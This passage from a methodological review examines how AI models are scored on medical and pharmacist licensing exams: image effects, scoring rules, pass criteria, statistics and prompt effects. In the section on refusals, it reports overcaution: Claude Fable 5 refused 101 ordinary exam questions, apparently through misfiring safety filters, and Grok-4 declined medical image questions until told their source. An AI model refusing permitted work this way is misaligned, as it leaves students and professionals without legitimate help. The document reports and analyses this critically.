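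The candidates found the three kinds of question about equally hard, so the text-only subset was easier for the model but not for people. This may not hold for the pharmacist exam, where the images are mostly graphs and chemical structures.

### Asking the same question with and without its image

Models may score low on image items for reasons other than the images, since these items also cover different subjects and may be harder in other ways. To isolate the effect of the images, Xun and colleagues tested 20 models twice on the same 2,579 image items from the Japanese examinations, once with the pictures and once without. The text stayed the same, including any mention of the missing figure.

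Each item then has one of four outcomes. Xun and colleagues give an example of each from the 2021 physician examination, answered by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- **Correct both times.** The item shows a chart for grading kidney disease and asks what its horizontal axis measures. The answer, protein in the urine, is textbook knowledge.
- **Correct only with the image.** A graph shows hormone levels during and after pregnancy. With it, the model recognised prolactin by its surges after birth. Without it, the model chose a different hormone.
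- **Correct only without the image.** A 25-day-old baby vomits after feeds but is gaining weight. From the text alone, the model correctly chose to lay the baby on its right side. With the X-ray, it diagnosed a twisted bowel and chose emergency surgery.
- **Wrong both times.** A chest scan shows an enlarged right ventricle. The model chose the right atrium with the scan and the left atrium without it.

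The *net image effect* is a model's accuracy with images minus its accuracy without them. This equals the share of items it gets right only with the image minus the share it gets right only without it.

| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without | Right only with | Right only without | Net image effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.7% | 56.8% | 26.6% | 3.7% | +22.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4% | 60.0% | 24.9% | 4.5% | +20.4 |
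| Gemma 4 31B | 62.8% | 48.1% | 20.4% | 5.7% | +14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.4% | 54.7% | 12.2% | 7.5% | +4.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 36.3% | 34.8% | 10.9% | 9.4% | +1.5 |
| Hulu-Med 4B | 23.1% | 22.8% | 8.3% | 8.0% | +0.3 |

On the image questions, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored two points apart without the images and twenty points apart with them, so most of the difference between them comes from the images. GPT-5 answered more than half of these questions correctly without the images. Many questions that researchers discard as unanswerable can therefore be answered from the text, and counting them all as wrong, as Kunitsu did, gives the lowest score the model could have received.

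Removing the images had almost no net effect on the score of Hulu-Med 4B, a small model specialised for medicine, but 16% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Either the images had misled the model about as often as they helped it, or its answers varied for reasons unrelated to the images.

Xun and colleagues looked at 185 multiple-choice questions whose answer options are pictures. A model that cannot read the pictures can only guess, and would score about 20%. The commercial models averaged 58.6% and the general-purpose open models 43.8%. The eight medical models accept images and were trained specifically for medicine, but they averaged 19.8%, which suggests they were guessing.

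One result in the same paper looks wrong. Xun and colleagues report that every model scored below chance on 52 pharmacist items with chemical structures as options, and that the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 9.6%, or about 47 wrong answers. But Gemini 2.5 Pro got 93.0% on all 430 pharmacist image items, which means only 30 wrong answers in total. A scoring fault in the smaller test seems the most likely explanation, so the result is poor evidence that models cannot read chemical structures.

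The size of the net effect also depends on how the testers treat refusals. Without the images, GPT-5 left 11% of the answers blank and GPT-5 mini 20%, usually with a note that the figure was missing. Xun and colleagues count these as wrong, which gives GPT-5 mini the largest net effect of any model, at +23.1 points. Excluding the refused items lowers the net effect to +12.2 for GPT-5 mini and +17.0 for GPT-5. When the testers told both models to guess, the models got about 25% of the refused items right, so most of those items did require the image.

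### Why pharmacists' images matter more than physicians'

The net effect varies greatly between professions. The table gives averages for the six commercial models. The last column is a rough calculation from Xun and colleagues' figures that applies the average effect for each type of image to the mix of images in each profession's papers.

| Profession | Image items | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Net image effect | Effect expected from image types alone |
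|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 568 | 81.8% | 87.5% | +5.7 | +12 |
| Dentist | 771 | 49.2% | 57.2% | +8.0 | +12 |
| Radiological technologist | 171 | 33.3% | 60.6% | +27.3 | +14 |
| Pharmacist | 430 | 45.0% | 76.5% | +31.6 | +27 |
| Nurse | 51 | 35.0% | 70.3% | +35.3 | +19 |
| Public health nurse | 36 | 32.4% | 72.2% | +39.8 | +24 |

Image questions in the physicians' exams often give a patient's age, symptoms, examination findings and test results, along with an X-ray or scan consistent with them. A model with enough medical knowledge can work out the diagnosis from the text alone. On questions with scans, the commercial models scored 68.1% without the image and 77.3% with it. Clinical photographs, which make up most of the images in the dentists' exams, raised scores by 7.6 points.

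More than four fifths of the image questions on the pharmacist exam use charts, graphs, tables or chemical structures. The text usually gives the figure's topic but not its contents. For example, a question may ask which drug a curve represents, and a model can't work that out from pharmacology without seeing the curve. Seeing the images raised the commercial models' accuracy by 24.4 percentage points on charts, graphs and tables, and by 38.1 points on chemical structures, from 37.0% to 75.1%.

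By the rough calculation, image type accounts for about 16 points of the 26-point gap between physicians and pharmacists, but only 13 points of the 34-point gap between physicians and public health nurses. The rest presumably comes from how the questions use their images. A table of blood results beside a detailed case history is less essential than a table of population statistics that is the whole subject of the question. The nursing figures are also less certain because they come from few items.

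When a study leaves out image questions, the text-only score is a worse guide to the full score on the pharmacist examination than on the physician examination. The model could have answered many of the physicians' image questions without the images, but the pharmacists' image questions depend more on reading a figure.

### Whether models use the images they are given

Physicians' questions are therefore a weak test of whether a model uses images, and several studies have found no benefit from including the images. *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* reports an early test on 108 questions from the physicians' 2023 exam, each asked with and without its images. GPT-4V got 73 right with the images and 78 without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

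The Spanish residency examination (MIR) ranks medical graduates for specialist training posts. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues tested two open models, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B (a version of Gemma-3-27B with extra medical training), on the exam's 171 usable image questions from 2019 to 2025. Each model answered every question three times: with its own image, with no image, and with the image from a different question.

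| Model | Correct image | No image | Another question's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.8% | 69.6% | 67.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 62.6% | 64.9% | 63.2% |

Accuracy was the same, within the margin of error, whichever image the models had. The images changed between 13% and 20% of the answers, but about as often for the worse as for the better. The models answered more than half of the questions correctly under all three conditions. The margins of error allow for a true benefit of up to about three points. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues had the models answer without writing out any reasoning and tested none larger than 27 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to stronger systems.

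Replacing an image with the wrong one is a more demanding test than removing it. A model that uses the image should do worse with someone else's X-ray than with none, because the wrong X-ray points to a wrong answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, with each X-ray replaced by one that reversed the correct answer. One model answered yes whatever the X-ray showed, and another changed its answers without following the X-rays. Four others used the images, but after the swap they still gave about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. The questions came from hospital records, not an examination, but the results show that a model can score reasonably well while making little use of the image.

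How testers withhold the image can also affect the result. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) used 60 Italian medical examination questions and replaced each picture with the same blank one, so the models still received an image. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues removed the image without telling the models, because earlier researchers had found that accuracy drops when a model is told it is guessing without the image.

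The Polish study is the most useful for assessing current models. It uses 286 image questions from the examinations that licensed doctors and dentists take to become specialists. Pokrywka and colleagues judged that only 15 could be answered reliably from the text, 140 depended mainly on the image, and 131 needed both. The models made better use of the question text than of the image, and they did worse on the questions that depended mainly on the image.

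Pokrywka and colleagues also had human candidates' answers to some of the questions. The candidates averaged about 70% on both the text-only and the image questions. GPT-5.6 was the only model to beat them on the image questions. It scored 86.7% on text and 77.8% on images, a lead of 17 points on text but less than 8 on images. Letting GPT-5.6 reason before answering raised its text-only score by nearly 8 points but its image score by only about one.

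## How answers become a score and a pass

Researchers mark a model's examination answers, decide how to treat missing ones, and compare the total with a pass mark or with human candidates' scores. Their choices can affect the result, so a model that passes under one team's rules might fail under the ministry's.

### Exact-match scoring and guessing

Under *exact-match scoring*, a model earns credit for a question only if it chooses every option in the answer key and no others. Human candidates for the pharmacist examination face the same rule. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of 2025 on 793 questions from the Japanese physician examinations of 2019 and 2025. Adding unnecessary options to one-answer questions was one of the three common kinds of mistake.

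Some items have more than one acceptable answer, and a scoring program has to store them all. For two items in the 2025 pharmacist exam, the ministry accepts any two of three listed options, according to its notice *第110回薬剤師国家試験合格基準及び正答について* (2025).

The *guessing baseline* is the score that random choices would earn on average. In the ministry's key for the 107th paper, 189 items have one answer, 155 have two, and item 328 has none. With a one in five chance on the first kind and one in ten on the second, the baseline is:

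> (189 × 0.2 + 155 × 0.1) ÷ 344 = 53.3 ÷ 344 ≈ 15.5%

If the ministry gave half a mark for each correct option on a two-answer item, the baseline would be about 29%. Exact matching makes guessing much less effective, and 53 correct answers are far short of the 217 a candidate needs.

The baseline also helps reveal faulty tests, because a model with no medical knowledge should still score about as well as a guesser. When Liu and colleagues ran 33 models on the text version of KokushiMD-10, six scored zero on all 50 examinations. GPT-3.5 averaged 14 points on the pharmacist papers of 2020 to 2024, which are worth about 690 points each. Guessing would earn more than 80 points even without the image items, and Sato and colleagues (2025) measured 268 points for GPT-3.5 on the 2022 paper. Liu and colleagues had told the models to reply only in a fixed format, so the scoring program most likely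 could not read many of the replies. Sato and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting any reply whose content matched the right option, even if it left out the option's number.

Among the text-only items of the 107th paper, Sato and Ogasawara found that GPT-4 got 87.7% of the 146 one-answer items right and 72.5% of the 138 two-answer items. This gap could arise even if GPT-4 knew the subjects of both kinds of item equally well. A model with an 85% chance of finding each correct option would find both about 72% of the time, if the two chances were independent.

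Part of the gap also comes from the structure of the exam, because the essential items are easier and all have one answer. Without them, GPT-4's accuracy on one-answer items falls to about 84%, which leaves a gap of about 12 points. In Kunitsu's test of GPT-4 on almost the same items, the gap was smaller, at 81.1% against 75.0%. Without the essential items, it nearly disappears, at 76.4% against 75.0%.

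### Counting refusals

A model may also decline to answer. In the June 2026 test of the 107th paper, Claude Fable 5 gave no final answer to 101 of the 345 items. It answered the other 244 and got 241 of them right. Sato and colleagues (2026) report this result in two ways:

- **Overall accuracy** counts refusals as wrong: 241 ÷ 345 = 69.9%.
- **Conditional accuracy** leaves them out: 241 ÷ 244 = 98.8%.

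The model refused 18 of the 20 biology items and 29 of the 40 pharmacology items, but none of the 95 practice items. Sato and colleagues suspect that safety filters against dangerous biology and chemistry reacted to ordinary questions about toxins, microorganisms and drug mechanisms, but they could not inspect the filters to check.

Overall accuracy is the better guide for someone deciding whether to use the product. A student asking Claude Fable 5 this paper's pharmacology questions would have got no answer to nearly three in four. Conditional accuracy comes closer to measuring what the model knows, but only on the questions it accepted. It is almost no use for biology, where the model answered two questions. If the model had answered the 101 questions it refused, its total score could have been anywhere from 69.9% to 99.1%, and the top of that range equals GPT-5.5's score.

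For a pharmacist relying on the answers, the number of wrong ones may matter most, because a refusal at least sends the pharmacist to another source. Claude Fable 5 gave three wrong answers. GPT-5.5 also lost three items, and the other two models lost more. Sato and colleagues' 2025 comparison classed both missing and wrong answers as "hallucinations".

Other teams ask again when a model refuses. In the physician examination test by Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, Grok-4 declined six image questions that showed faces, genitals or other identifiable body parts. It answered after the researchers told it that the questions came from a medical licensing examination. Grok-4 finished with 758 of 793 correct, or 95.6%, just above their 95% standard for a dependable teaching tool. If it got all six of those questions right on the second try, counting the refusals as wrong would lower its score to 94.8%.

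### What a pass leaves out

A human candidate has to meet every condition in the ministry's notice to pass the 107th paper, but researchers often check only the overall mark. The models that passed on this basis in the 2025 comparison by Sato and colleagues included three that could not take images and scored zero on all 61 diagram items (o1-mini, o1-preview and the standard version of Perplexity).

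The minimum for each subject is harder to meet for models that answer only the items without diagrams. A candidate must get at least five of the 15 essential physics, chemistry and biology items right, and Sato and Ogasawara count only six without a diagram. Each of the three models would therefore have needed five of those six.

Claude Fable 5's pass is even more doubtful. Its score of 69.9% exceeded the 62.9% passing threshold, as Sato and colleagues (2026) report, but candidates also need 63 of the 90 essential items. If the model refused essential and general items at the same rate within each subject, it would have got only about 57 essential items right. It would also have answered about four of the 15 essential pharmacology items, one short of the minimum of five. This is only an estimate, because the published subject totals do not show how the refusals were divided between essential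 and general items, but a human candidate with these figures would have failed.

Researchers also skip the rule on prohibited choices, since the ministry does not announce which choices are prohibited. The Medical Ethics Council, which advises the ministry, explains in its basic policy for the pharmacist examination, *薬剤師国家試験のあり方に関する基本方針* (2026), that these choices are meant to identify candidates whose mistaken ideas would lead them to break the law, violate ethics or seriously harm patients or public health. The council also asks question writers to make sure that candidates do not fail by accident.

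The limit of two prohibited choices matters more for weaker models. GPT-4 missed 95 items on the 107th paper, and nobody outside the ministry knows how many of those answers were prohibited. GPT-5.5 missed three, so it would exceed the limit only if all three were prohibited choices, which is possible but very unlikely.

For the physician examination, *The Advanced Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Detecting Contraindicated Options* (Yano, Ohashi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1 on 15 text questions that contained prohibited options. It asked each model for the right answer and then for the prohibited option. In Japanese, GPT-4 answered 12 questions correctly and identified 11 prohibited options, while o1 answered all 15 and identified 13. The examination penalises only choosing a prohibited option, which o1 never did, although it could not always identify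 the dangerous option when asked. GPT-4 gave three wrong answers, so it chose at most three prohibited options, and a candidate fails for choosing more than three over the whole examination. Fifteen questions are too few to say much about either model.

The pass mark also changes each year. The table comes from the 107th and 110th notices and the ministry's notices for the other three exams, *第108回薬剤師国家試験合格基準及び正答について* (2023), *第109回薬剤師国家試験合格基準及び正答について* (2024) and *第111回薬剤師国家試験合格基準及び正答について* (2026).

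| Paper | Year | Points needed | Points available | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107th | 2022 | 434 | 690 | 62.9% |
| 108th | 2023 | 470 | 690 | 68.1% |
| 109th | 2024 | 420 | 688 | 61.0% |
| 110th | 2025 | 426 | 690 | 61.7% |
| 111th | 2026 | 426 | 686 | 62.1% |

The minimums for the essential items are fixed, but the ministry sets the overall pass mark from the candidates' mean and standard deviation, after adjusting for difficulty. This is why the pass rate hardly changed between 2022 and 2023 (68.0% and 69.0%) even though the pass mark rose by 36 points. GPT-4's total on the 108th exam was a fail when Kunitsu counted image items as wrong, but it would have exactly met the previous year's overall mark.

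Some researchers borrow a pass mark from a different examination. *Evaluating the performance of ChatGPT-4 on the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Assessment* reports that the model scored 76.3% on 573 questions, compares this with the pass mark of around 70% for an examination taken by British general practitioners, and concludes that the model could pass the final-year medical school examination. As with the 60% mark on MedQA, the comparison shows that the model did well but doesn't establish that it would have passed.

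### Sampling error and repeated runs

Even with the scoring rules settled, a percentage is only an estimate of how a model would do on questions of the same kind. The usual margin of error for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* items is:

> 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For GPT-4's 72.5% on 345 items, this gives a margin of about 4.7 percentage points, so the *95% confidence interval* runs from 67.8% to 77.2%. If researchers drew many sets of 345 similar questions and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. The 62.9% pass mark is well below GPT-4's interval. The candidates' average of 68.2% is just inside it, so GPT-4 might not have had the same lead on another exam paper. The lead is probably more certain than the interval suggests, because a harder paper would also lower the candidates' average.

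Subject scores are much less certain. GPT-4 got 7 of the 20 chemistry items right, and the formula gives a range of 14% to 56%. The formula also fails near 100%, where its upper limit can exceed 100%. The Wilson interval corrects for this and gives GPT-5.5 a range of 97.5% to 99.7%.

Models can also change their answers when asked the same question again. Chatbots choose words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called *temperature*, and companies update their models without renaming them. Either could explain why GPT-4 scored 78.2% in Kunitsu's test and 80.0% in Sato and Ogasawara's on nearly the same text-only items. Sato and Ogasawara could not tell which, because they thought Kunitsu had not given a test date. Kunitsu's paper gives one, seven months before theirs, so an update is possible.

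The difference between the two totals is well within the margin of error, but it understates how many individual answers changed. GPT-4's correct answers in the practice section rose from 70 to 79 out of 91, excluding item 328. In pathophysiology, they fell from 34 out of 38 to 27 out of 37. So at least fifteen answers must have changed between right and wrong, and most of these changes cancelled out in the total. A team that ran only one of these tests could have drawn quite different conclusions about GPT-4's weak subjects, depending on which one it ran.

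Sato and colleagues entered each question only once in both their 2025 and 2026 tests. In 2025 they pointed out that human candidates also sit the examination only once. That makes the conditions comparable, but the ministry has to decide from a single sitting, whereas researchers can test a model repeatedly. Several runs would show how much of a two-point difference between models is due to chance.

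### Comparing two models on the same items

Comparing two models' confidence intervals wastes information when both models took the same exam. Questions that both answer correctly or both answer incorrectly don't help to tell the models apart, so the useful comparison is how often each model is right where the other is wrong.

Suppose model A gets 290 of 345 items right (84.1%) and model B gets 276 (80.0%). These invented figures show how their answers might overlap:

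| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 262 | 28 |
| **A wrong** | 14 | 41 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the 42 items on which one model was right and the other wrong. If the models were equally good, each would be expected to win about half of these. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

> (28 − 14)² ÷ (28 + 14) = 196 ÷ 42 ≈ 4.7

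A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.03). A test that treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would not find the lead significant (p ≈ 0.16).

The result depends on how far the two models' correct answers overlap. If only A had answered 50 of the items correctly, and only B another 36, the totals would still be 290 and 276, but the statistic would be 196 ÷ 86, or about 2.3, and the lead would not be significant. Readers therefore cannot run the test from two published percentages. They need each model's result on every item, or at least the four counts in the table.

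Total scores alone are sometimes enough to tell whether two models differ significantly. On the 107th paper, GPT-5.5 missed three items and Gemini 3.5 Flash missed six. No matter how many of those misses they shared, the difference is not significant by the exact McNemar test. Claude Opus 4.8 missed eleven. Its difference from GPT-5.5 is significant if the two models shared at least one miss, and just short of significance if they shared none (p ≈ 0.06).

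Liu, Okuhara and colleagues compared their four models with Fisher's exact test, which treats the scores as coming from separate sets of questions, and found no significant overall differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correct answers, 771 of 793, and Grok-4 the fewest, 758. If these two models missed ten or more of the same questions, the difference between them would be significant under McNemar's test, before any correction for testing several pairs of models. Other researchers can check this because the paper's supplementary material includes every model's answers.

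The test treats each model's answers as fixed, so it cannot show whether the same model would score higher again on a second run.

### Average candidates and licensed pharmacists

Researchers often compare a model with the average candidate. After the best models of 2024 beat the candidates' 68.2% average, Sato and colleagues suggested that AI may have a broader knowledge base than novice pharmacists. But that average includes the nearly one third of candidates who failed and did not become pharmacists that year.

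The average among successful candidates must have been higher. If every failing candidate had scored just below the pass mark, those who passed would have averaged about 70.7%. If the failing candidates had averaged 55%, which seems more realistic, those who passed would have averaged about 74%, slightly more than GPT-4's 72.5%. The best models of 2024 scored 83% to 87%, well above either estimate.

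The average also depends on who takes the examination. In 2026, 38% of candidates were graduates of six-year programmes from earlier years, and their pass rate was again less than half that of new graduates, according to the ministry's *第111回薬剤師国家試験の結果について* (2026). A model with the same score could therefore beat the average candidate more easily in a year when more people were retaking the examination.

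Some human baselines are harder to beat than others. For the physician examination, Kasai and colleagues used a baseline that always chose the students' most popular answer, which cancels out many individual mistakes. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues used students' results to sort questions by difficulty. On the hardest questions, which fewer than 70% of medical students answered correctly, the four models scored between 87.2% and 93.2%. A single overall average could hide this lead over students on difficult questions.

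None of these groups consists of practising professionals. Neither Kunitsu nor Sato and colleagues gave the 107th paper to working pharmacists, who might well do worse than new graduates. After ten years in a hospital, a pharmacist has probably forgotten some of the physics and chemistry, but has learned to question a doubtful prescription, look up a dose and notice that a patient is not taking a medicine. According to the Medical Ethics Council, the examination covers the minimum knowledge and skills that a pharmacist needs to start practising. Experienced pharmacists' scores on it would be a poor measure of what they have learned since.

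## How prompts, worked examples and option order change the answer

A model's score also depends on how the tester words the question and reads the reply. Two teams can use the same items and key and report different accuracies because one asked for only a letter and the other asked for written reasoning. These choices have changed small models' scores by ten points or more. The strongest models of 2026 have little room to improve with a better prompt, though most of the evidence on prompts and option order comes from older models.

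### One question, three prompts

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested MedGemma, Google's open medical model, on 4,183 items from MedMCQA, the Indian entrance-examination set. One of the items asks about gout. A zero-shot prompt for it looks roughly like this:

> Choose the correct option.  
> Which drug is used for the treatment of acute gout?  
> A. Allopurinol  B. Colchicine  C. Probenecid  D. Febuxostat  
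> Reply with one letter only.

The key is B. Allopurinol, the most tempting distractor, prevents later attacks but does not treat the current one.

The few-shot version below borrows a solved example from Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, who tested GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, on the same set:

> Which is not a third-generation cephalosporin?  
> A. Ceftriaxone  B. Cefotaxime  C. Ceftizoxime  D. Cefuroxime  
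> Answer: D  
> *(two more solved questions)*  
> Which drug is used for the treatment of acute gout?  
> A. Allopurinol  B. Colchicine  C. Probenecid  D. Febuxostat  
> Answer:

A chain-of-thought prompt keeps the question and changes the last line, for example to "Think step by step, then give one letter." Testers can also add solved examples, which then usually include written reasoning.

### From the reply to a letter

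A reply of just "B" is easy to score, but a chain-of-thought reply may run to hundreds of words and mention every option by its letter, so the scoring program needs a rule for deciding which letter counts as the answer.

Teams use different rules to extract the answer from a model's reply. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, told their models to finish with a line giving the answer, looked for the letter at the end of the reply, and dropped the replies they could not read (3% at most). Sadanandan and Behzadan took the first valid match in the reply and counted unreadable replies as wrong. Ono and colleagues, who built YakugakuQA, found that some small models added unrequested explanations, so they kept only the selected option.

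A scoring program that takes the first option letter it finds can record the wrong answer when the model reasons aloud. One of Sadanandan and Behzadan's examples describes a baby with white, curd-like patches in the mouth, and the correct answer is D, candidiasis. When asked for a letter, MedGemma answered D. When asked to reason, it went through the options in order, beginning with "A) Tuberculosis", which it called rare in children. It was still discussing option B when it reached the testers' limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reply contains no conclusion, but the recorded answer is A, most likely because the program picked up the letter from the start of the list.

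Only 2.1% of the chain-of-thought replies were unreadable, which the two researchers argue is too few to explain the lower score. But that figure counts only replies in which the program found no letter and leaves out any in which it found the wrong one.

### Writing an answer and comparing letter probabilities

A tester can score a model without reading its replies by comparing the probabilities it gives to the answer letters. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. After the gout prompt, a model might give 40% to "The", 30% to "B" and 15% to "A" (invented figures). If the model generates its answer, it writes "The" and continues the sentence, and the program then has to find the letter in the reply. If the tester compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D, the answer is B.

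The word "cloze" can refer to two different methods. Sadanandan and Behzadan call the comparison of letters "cloze scoring". Frisoni, Cocchieri and colleagues (2024), in *To Generate or to Retrieve?*, use "cloze prompting" for an older method, in which the model never sees the list of options and the tester measures how probable the full text of each answer is. The older method tends to mix up how likely an answer is to be correct with how common its wording is. On a question about gout, "colchicine" and "a short course of colchicine" would get different scores because they are worded differently. Comparing letters avoids this and lets the model weigh the options against each other.

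Scoring by letter probabilities suits open models better than commercial chatbots, which often do not provide these probabilities. It also needs an extra rule for the Japanese pharmacist exam, where nearly half the questions have two correct answers.

### What happened to MedGemma

The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma. The last two columns measure position bias. One has the published figures, and the other has figures calculated from the published answer counts using the researchers' formula.

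| Method | Accuracy | Share of answers that were A | Position bias, published | Position bias, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 51.8% | – | 0.013 | – |
| Zero-shot | 47.6% | 45.9% | 0.137 | 0.07 |
| Question and options, no instruction | 43.0% | 41.2% | 0.096 | 0.05 |
| Chain of thought | 41.9% | 52.3% | 0.275 | 0.10 |
| Three examples with chain of thought | 40.8% | 68.4% | 0.413 | 0.18 |
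| Three examples | 35.7% | 76.0% | 0.472 | 0.22 |

MedGemma scored lowest when three solved examples were added to the prompt, which made it choose A for three questions out of four. A is the correct answer to 32.2% of the questions, so always answering A would have scored only 3.5 points less than MedGemma did. Even leaving out the one-sentence instruction lowered its score by 4.6 points.

The formula for position bias compares how often the model picks each position with how often that position is correct:

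> position bias = ¼ × the sum, over A to D, of |share of the model's answers − share of correct answers|

For the zero-shot prompt, the four differences are 13.7, 3.0, 3.6 and 7.1 percentage points. Their mean is 6.85 points, or 0.0685, exactly half the published 0.137. The other published figures are also too high, by varying amounts. On this set the formula cannot give more than about 0.39, even for a model that always picks the letter that is least often correct, so 0.472 must come from some other calculation. However, the pattern is the same in both columns, and the answer counts alone show a strong bias towards A.

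Chain of thought lowered MedGemma's published accuracy by 5.7 points, from 47.6% to 41.9%. It turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance by McNemar's test. However, these counts don't match the published accuracies. Together with the 1,511 items that MedGemma got right under both prompts, they imply accuracies of 54.1% and 48.4%, which are about 6.5 points higher, though the difference between the prompts is the same.

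Some of the failures look like real mistakes in reasoning. On the gout question, MedGemma correctly described colchicine as effective for acute attacks, then cited its side effects and chose allopurinol. On a question about organophosphate poisoning, it named the right antidote, atropine, but chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. Sadanandan and Behzadan blame long reasoning chains because about nine in ten of the failed replies they examined were longer than 500 characters, but this is weak evidence without the lengths of the successful replies. Because of the token limit and the first-match rule, the published figures don't show how much of the 5.7 points came from bad reasoning rather than errors in extracting the answers.

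Letter probabilities scored 4.2 points higher than the zero-shot prompt, which is also a little puzzling. The testers set the temperature to zero, so the model always wrote its most probable token. Whenever a reply opened with a letter, it should have been the letter the probability method chose. The gap must therefore come from replies that opened with something else, or from a difference between the two set-ups. Only 1.4% of the zero-shot replies were unreadable, which could explain at most about a third of the gap.

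The 27-billion-parameter version scored 64.5% on 1,000 items when letter probabilities determined its answers. The two researchers compare this with 38.2% from written answers and conclude that the larger model has much more knowledge than its written answers show. The comparison does not support this conclusion, because the 38.2% comes from PubMedQA, a different test that uses yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts.

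The paper also used PubMedQA to test how much background text to put in the prompt. The smaller model scored 45.8% with the full abstract and 34.5% with none. As the paper describes the conditions, the model scored 44.5% with only the last half of the words and 13.8% with only the first half. It also did much better with only the concluding sentences (41.9%) than with only the introduction (28.9%). The paper nevertheless reports that the model depends on the opening of the text and advises testers to cut from the end. That advice is probably backwards, because abstracts usually state their findings at the end.

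### Shuffling the options

A pharmacist who knows that colchicine treats acute gout will choose it whether it is option B or option D. Testers check whether a model does the same by reordering the options and asking again. Sadanandan and Behzadan reordered the options in four ways and report that MedGemma changed its answer 59.1% of the time on average, a rate they call unacceptable for clinical use.

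A model's flip rate, the share of items on which its answer changes when the options are reordered, depends on whether the program compares letters or the text of the options. If the tester moves every option down one place, a model that keeps choosing the same text must change its letter on every item. Its flip rate would be 100% if the program compares letters and zero if it compares text.

The accuracies help to show whether the program compared the new letters with the old key. If it did, a consistent model would lose credit for right answers that moved and gain credit for a few wrong answers that landed on the correct option's old letter. The last column of the table gives the scores expected from this mistake for a consistent model with 47.6% accuracy.

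| Reordering | Answers changed | Published accuracy | Expected from a consistent model marked with the old key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 57.8% | 27.3% | 25.0% |
| Every option moved by one place | 72.9% | 20.2% | 17.5% |
| Every option moved by two places | 69.7% | 21.9% | 17.5% |
| Only the wrong options swapped | 36.1% | 47.6% | 47.6% |

The match is close. (The paper's text gives a drop of 8.9 points for the last row, but its table gives zero.) A model that kept repeating the same letter, whatever the letter stood for, would produce the same accuracies with a correct key, so the accuracies alone are not conclusive.

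A second test in the paper nearly settles the question. The researchers asked MedGemma 1,000 of the questions in four different orders, converted each answer back to the original lettering, and took a majority vote. Accuracy for a single order averaged 45.1% and varied by less than two points between orders. A model that mostly followed letters would have scored far lower. The large drops in the first test are therefore probably a marking error, and the 59.1% probably counts letters. However, the researchers did handle the key correctly in at least one printed example, where the correct artery moved from B to A, MedGemma chose B again, and they marked it wrong.

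In the voting test, MedGemma's answers under the four option orders matched 70% of the time on average, so order affects many individual questions, though most of these changes cancel out in the total score. Voting across the four orders raised accuracy to 49.0%, about four points above the average for a single order.

### Larger models and a disputed drop

Other teams have shuffled the options of the same MedMCQA questions. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did so with two open models as a side check in *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, a study of distractors. Guan and colleagues tested the two OpenAI models, and Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini again.

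| Team | Model | Items | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | Not given here | 76.6% | 76.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Not given here | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| Guan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2,816 | 76.8% | 76.2% |
| Guan and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 2,816 | 66% | 64% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 200 | 69.5% | 42.5% |

Guan and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and recall and is close to accuracy on questions like these. Yang and colleagues found average shifts of less than one point for both models across six medical question sets. Qwen2.5-7B is not much larger than the small MedGemma, so a small model's score does not necessarily drop sharply when the options are reordered.

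The last row is very different. Xu and colleagues also report drops of 44.5 points on MedQA and 45 points on medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. They conclude that GPT-4o mini depends heavily on the position of the options. But two tests of the same model on the same question set gave losses of 2 and 27 points, and they cannot both be right. Sampling error on 200 items is about seven points either way, far too small to explain the difference.

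The obvious possible explanation for the low scores is that the answers were graded against the key from before the options were shuffled. Xu and colleagues do not describe how they remapped the key. If they had forgotten to, a model that followed the content would score about 25% after a random shuffle, however good it was, because about a quarter of its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones would match the old key by chance. GPT-4o mini scored 32.0%, 42.5% and 41.0% on the three sets. These scores are suspiciously low but too high for this mistake alone, unless the shuffles left more options in place than chance would.

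Another possibility is that the model had memorised the correct letters from its training data, and so did well on the original order and badly after a shuffle. If so, Guan and colleagues would have seen the same fall, because they started from the same public questions. The published figures do not show what went wrong, but the test with fourteen times as many questions is better evidence, and its result agrees with those for the other large models.

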